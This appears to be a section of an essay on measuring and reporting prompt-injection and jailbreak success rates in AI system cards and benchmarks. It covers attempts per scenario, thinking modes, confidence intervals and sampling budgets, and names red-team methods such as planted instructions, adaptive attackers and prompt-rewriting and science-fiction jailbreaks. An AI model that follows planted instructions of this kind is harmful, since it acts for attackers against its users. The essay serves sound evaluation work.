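A reader could take any of these numbers as the model's vulnerability to prompt injection. If every interface scenario had a 17.8% chance of failure on each attempt, all of them would almost certainly have failed within 200 attempts. Some did not, so the model evidently resisted attacks far better in some scenarios than in others.

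These percentages also come from very few scenarios. All the interface results at 200 attempts are multiples of one fourteenth, which matches the 14 test cases Anthropic lists for this test in a later card. The attacker therefore seems to have succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and 8 with them. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible tasks, the 95% intervals would be about 49% to 95% without safeguards and 29% to 82% with them. The 0% for coding probably comes from 40 scenarios, so the true success rate could be as high as 7%, even for the same attacker.

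The strength of the attacker mattered even more than the safeguards. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had completely resisted an earlier version of Shade, which made that version uninformative, so Gray Swan supplied a stronger one. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 without extended thinking against both. Within 200 attempts, the old attacker succeeded in 7% of the scenarios and the new one in 86%. Someone who compared these figures without noticing the change of attacker would conclude that the model had become far less safe.

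Anthropic thinks attacks would succeed less often in real use, because the test scenarios are simple, the model always encounters the planted instruction, and the attacker has practised against Claude. That is plausible, but the test still gives useful information about what a persistent attacker can do. Its percentages do not estimate how often users will suffer an attack.

### Thinking on and off

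Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeats several of these tests on newer models, with and without thinking. The table combines results from the two cards, all without added safeguards. Each figure is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke within the stated number of attempts, except in the tool-use test, where it is the estimated chance of breaking a scenario within that number.

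| Model and setting | Attempts | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, tool use | 100 | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 57.5% | 95.0% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 62.8% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 8.5% | 11.6% |

Thinking made Opus 4.8 much safer in the coding test and less safe in the browser test. With 40 coding scenarios and 129 browser scenarios, neither difference looks due to chance. The two differences for Opus 5 could easily be due to chance, since they amount to five scenarios in one test and four in the other.

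Anthropic describes the tool-use result for Opus 4.6 as a departure from earlier Claude models, which thinking had made more robust. It was still investigating the cause when it published the card, but its investigation was limited because it had no access to the test scenarios or the model's responses. The departure may be smaller than Anthropic's description suggests, because attackers also broke more scenarios with thinking than without it on two earlier models in the card's browser test (18.8% against 16.2% on Opus 4.5, and 54.2% against 49.4% on Sonnet 4.5).

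These comparisons have only two conditions, and safety does not always change in one direction as reasoning gets longer, as seen in the distilled R1 models. The attacks may also work better in one mode. An attacker who has practised on a model that reasons will keep the attacks that work on reasoning models, and these may be less effective when reasoning is off.

### Why the figures cannot rank developers

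The Opus 5 card also reports a test based on a public Gray Swan competition in which people tried to plant instructions that would make leading models take harmful actions. Participants found attacks for 28 new scenarios, and the testers kept 1,130 that worked on several models. Anthropic used these attacks to estimate an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
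|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

This is closer to a fair comparison than most published results because every model faced the same attacks with extended thinking on. The gap still depends on the number of attempts. Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 15 times as often as against Opus 5 with one attempt, and ten times as often with 15. If the 3.1% single-attempt success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol had applied equally to all scenarios, at least one of 15 independent attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time instead of 20%.

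The source of the attacks also biases the comparison. Participants developed some of the attacks in the collection on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's result is not directly comparable with the others. Thinking settings can cause a similar problem. If competitors attack models with thinking off, the collection will contain attacks that work in that mode, and a later test with thinking on may understate what an attacker could achieve. A benchmark built from a competition should therefore report the thinking mode for both the models that people attacked and the models it tests. Anthropic reports it only for the models tested.

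The percentages may also reflect different safeguards, because Anthropic tested the Claude models without their added safeguards and the other developers' models through their public services, which may have included some. This difference would normally make the Claude models look less safe by comparison, so it doesn't explain their lead.

A fixed collection of attacks also cannot show how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts. The competition's attacks succeeded against Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time in 15 attempts, but Shade, an adaptive attacker, succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios in up to 200 attempts. Both results can be correct because the scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts differ.

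Counting by attempt and counting by scenario can lead to opposite conclusions. For Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, adding a safeguard that inspects incoming material reduced the share of successful attack attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from eight to 11. In the graphical interface, Opus 5 with thinking failed in 0.54% of attempts, about 15 in 2,800. All of these failures occurred in one of the 14 scenarios, where it failed about 7.5% of the time.

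News reports often give an attack's success rate per attempt or per scenario, but not both. VentureBeat reported that Shade's attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts. In the same test, at least one attempt succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios. The 7.03% is an average over all 200 attempts per scenario, so it isn't the chance that an attacker's first attempt will succeed.

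The number of responses allowed per request can change how attacks rank within a single study. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt succeeded on 64% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 32% for the science-fiction attack. The rewriting attack could collect up to 25 responses per request, while the science-fiction attack could collect only one. When both could submit at most five, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the science-fiction attack's rose to 66%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

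Some developers publish too little for any comparison. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's card for Gemini 3 did not break down attack success by setting or give it for repeated attempts. Both companies have since released newer models, so this may not reflect their current reporting. Anthropic's higher published rates do not by themselves show that its models are weaker, because a success rate over 200 attempts will nearly always be higher than one for a single attempt.

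Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. But when tested as an agent without added safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model evaluated. Resisting instructions hidden by a third party is a separate property from refusing a user's own harmful requests, and a single safety ranking would hide the difference.

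### What a report needs to state

The table lists what readers need to know to interpret a success rate. The last column applies the list to the prompt-injection results in the Opus 5 card, which are unusually detailed.

| Information | Why it matters | Opus 5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p and top-k | They determine which responses can appear | No information |
| Reasoning effort | Its effect can go either way | Thinking on or off, no effort level |
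| Attempts per prompt or scenario | More attempts find more failures | 10, 15 or 200, depending on the test |
| Distinct-response ratio | It can reveal attempts that repeat one another | No information |
| Grader and its error rates | False alarms accumulate over attempts | A program checks the browser results; no error rates |
| Success rates at several N, with intervals | One N cannot show how fast risk grows | Several N in one test, two units in the others; no intervals in the tables |
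| Safeguards | They separate the model from the product | Results with and without them in most tests |

The program that checks the browser results avoids much of the grading problem because it can test whether the model carried out the attacker's action, without having to judge whether a written answer is harmful. A developer should still test the program on known successes and failures, since a faulty check would repeat the same error in every run.

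An average over repeated runs doesn't show how results vary between requests, though the developer already has that information. In another test of Opus 5, Anthropic ran each of 61 malicious coding requests ten times and reported a refusal rate of 89%, so the model did not refuse in about 67 of the 610 runs. Those runs could all come from seven requests or be spread over all 61, so the share of requests that the model fails to refuse at least once in ten attempts could be anywhere from 11% to 100%. Anthropic could replace this range with a single number by publishing how many of the ten runs were refused for each request.

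Nguyen and colleagues add that studies of attacks should sample as many responses to the unaltered requests as to the attack, at the same settings. Researchers should also use separate models to guide an attack and to grade its results, because an attack guided by a grader's scores will find responses that the grader misjudges. Nguyen and colleagues did not fully meet this requirement themselves, since Qwen3-30B helped to run two of the attacks and then graded them. Researchers should also repeat the whole experiment, because a hundred responses per request show how much the model's answers vary but still amount to one run.

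Confidence intervals for ASR@N should treat the prompt as the unit, since repeated responses to one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. A simple method is to draw 100 prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculate ASR@N from all their responses, and repeat this a few thousand times. The range of the middle 95% of results is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

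### More prompts or more samples

A tester who can afford a fixed number of responses has to divide them between prompts and samples per prompt. With n prompts and m samples of each, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

V_between / n + V_within / (n × m)

where V_between measures how much the failure rate differs from prompt to prompt and V_within is the average variance of a single verdict on the same prompt. The total n × m is fixed, so only the first term depends on the division, and it is smallest when n is as large as possible.

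The table shows four ways to divide 10,000 responses. It uses the widely spread failure rates from the discussion of repeated sampling, which averaged 1% and were below about 0.1% for half of the prompts. The margins are approximate 95% margins in percentage points, and those in the last row are very rough.

| Prompts × samples | Margin for the 1% average rate | ASR at the full number of samples | Prompts with a failure |
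|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | ±0.2 | 1% ± 0.2 at N = 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 × 10 | ±0.2 | 8% ± 1.7 at N = 10 | 80 |
| 100 × 100 | ±0.5 | 30% ± 9 at N = 100 | 30 |
| 10 × 1,000 | ±1.4 | 55% ± 31 at N = 1,000 | 5 or 6 |

Sampling 1,000 prompts ten times each measures the average rate almost as precisely as sampling 10,000 prompts once each, and it also measures ASR@10. In this example, V_within is 20 times V_between, so differences between prompts add less uncertainty than sampling does until m reaches about 20. Beyond that, the tester loses more and more precision in the average in exchange for results at a higher N.

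The first row requires 10,000 different prompts, which may cost more to write and check than the responses cost to generate. If a prompt costs c times as much as one sample, the best m for estimating the average rate is

√(c × V_within / V_between)

With the same failure rates, that is ten samples per prompt if c is 5 and about 45 if c is 100.

A tester who also needs ASR@100 can split the budget, for example by using half for five samples of each of 1,000 prompts and half for 100 samples of each of 50 of them. The 50 must be chosen at random, because choosing prompts that had already failed would find more failures but overstate ASR@100 for the whole set. The margin of error with 50 prompts would be about 13 points, and a fitted model of the failure rates could use the other 950 prompts to reduce it.

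The grader's false alarms limit how many samples per prompt are useful. With a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the grader would wrongly flag about 50 safe responses under every division in the table. These errors affect 0.5% of the safe prompts when 10,000 prompts get one sample each, but 39% when each prompt gets 100 samples. Reading the roughly 150 flagged responses by hand would take the same time in either case, so a tester should set aside time for it before paying for more samples.
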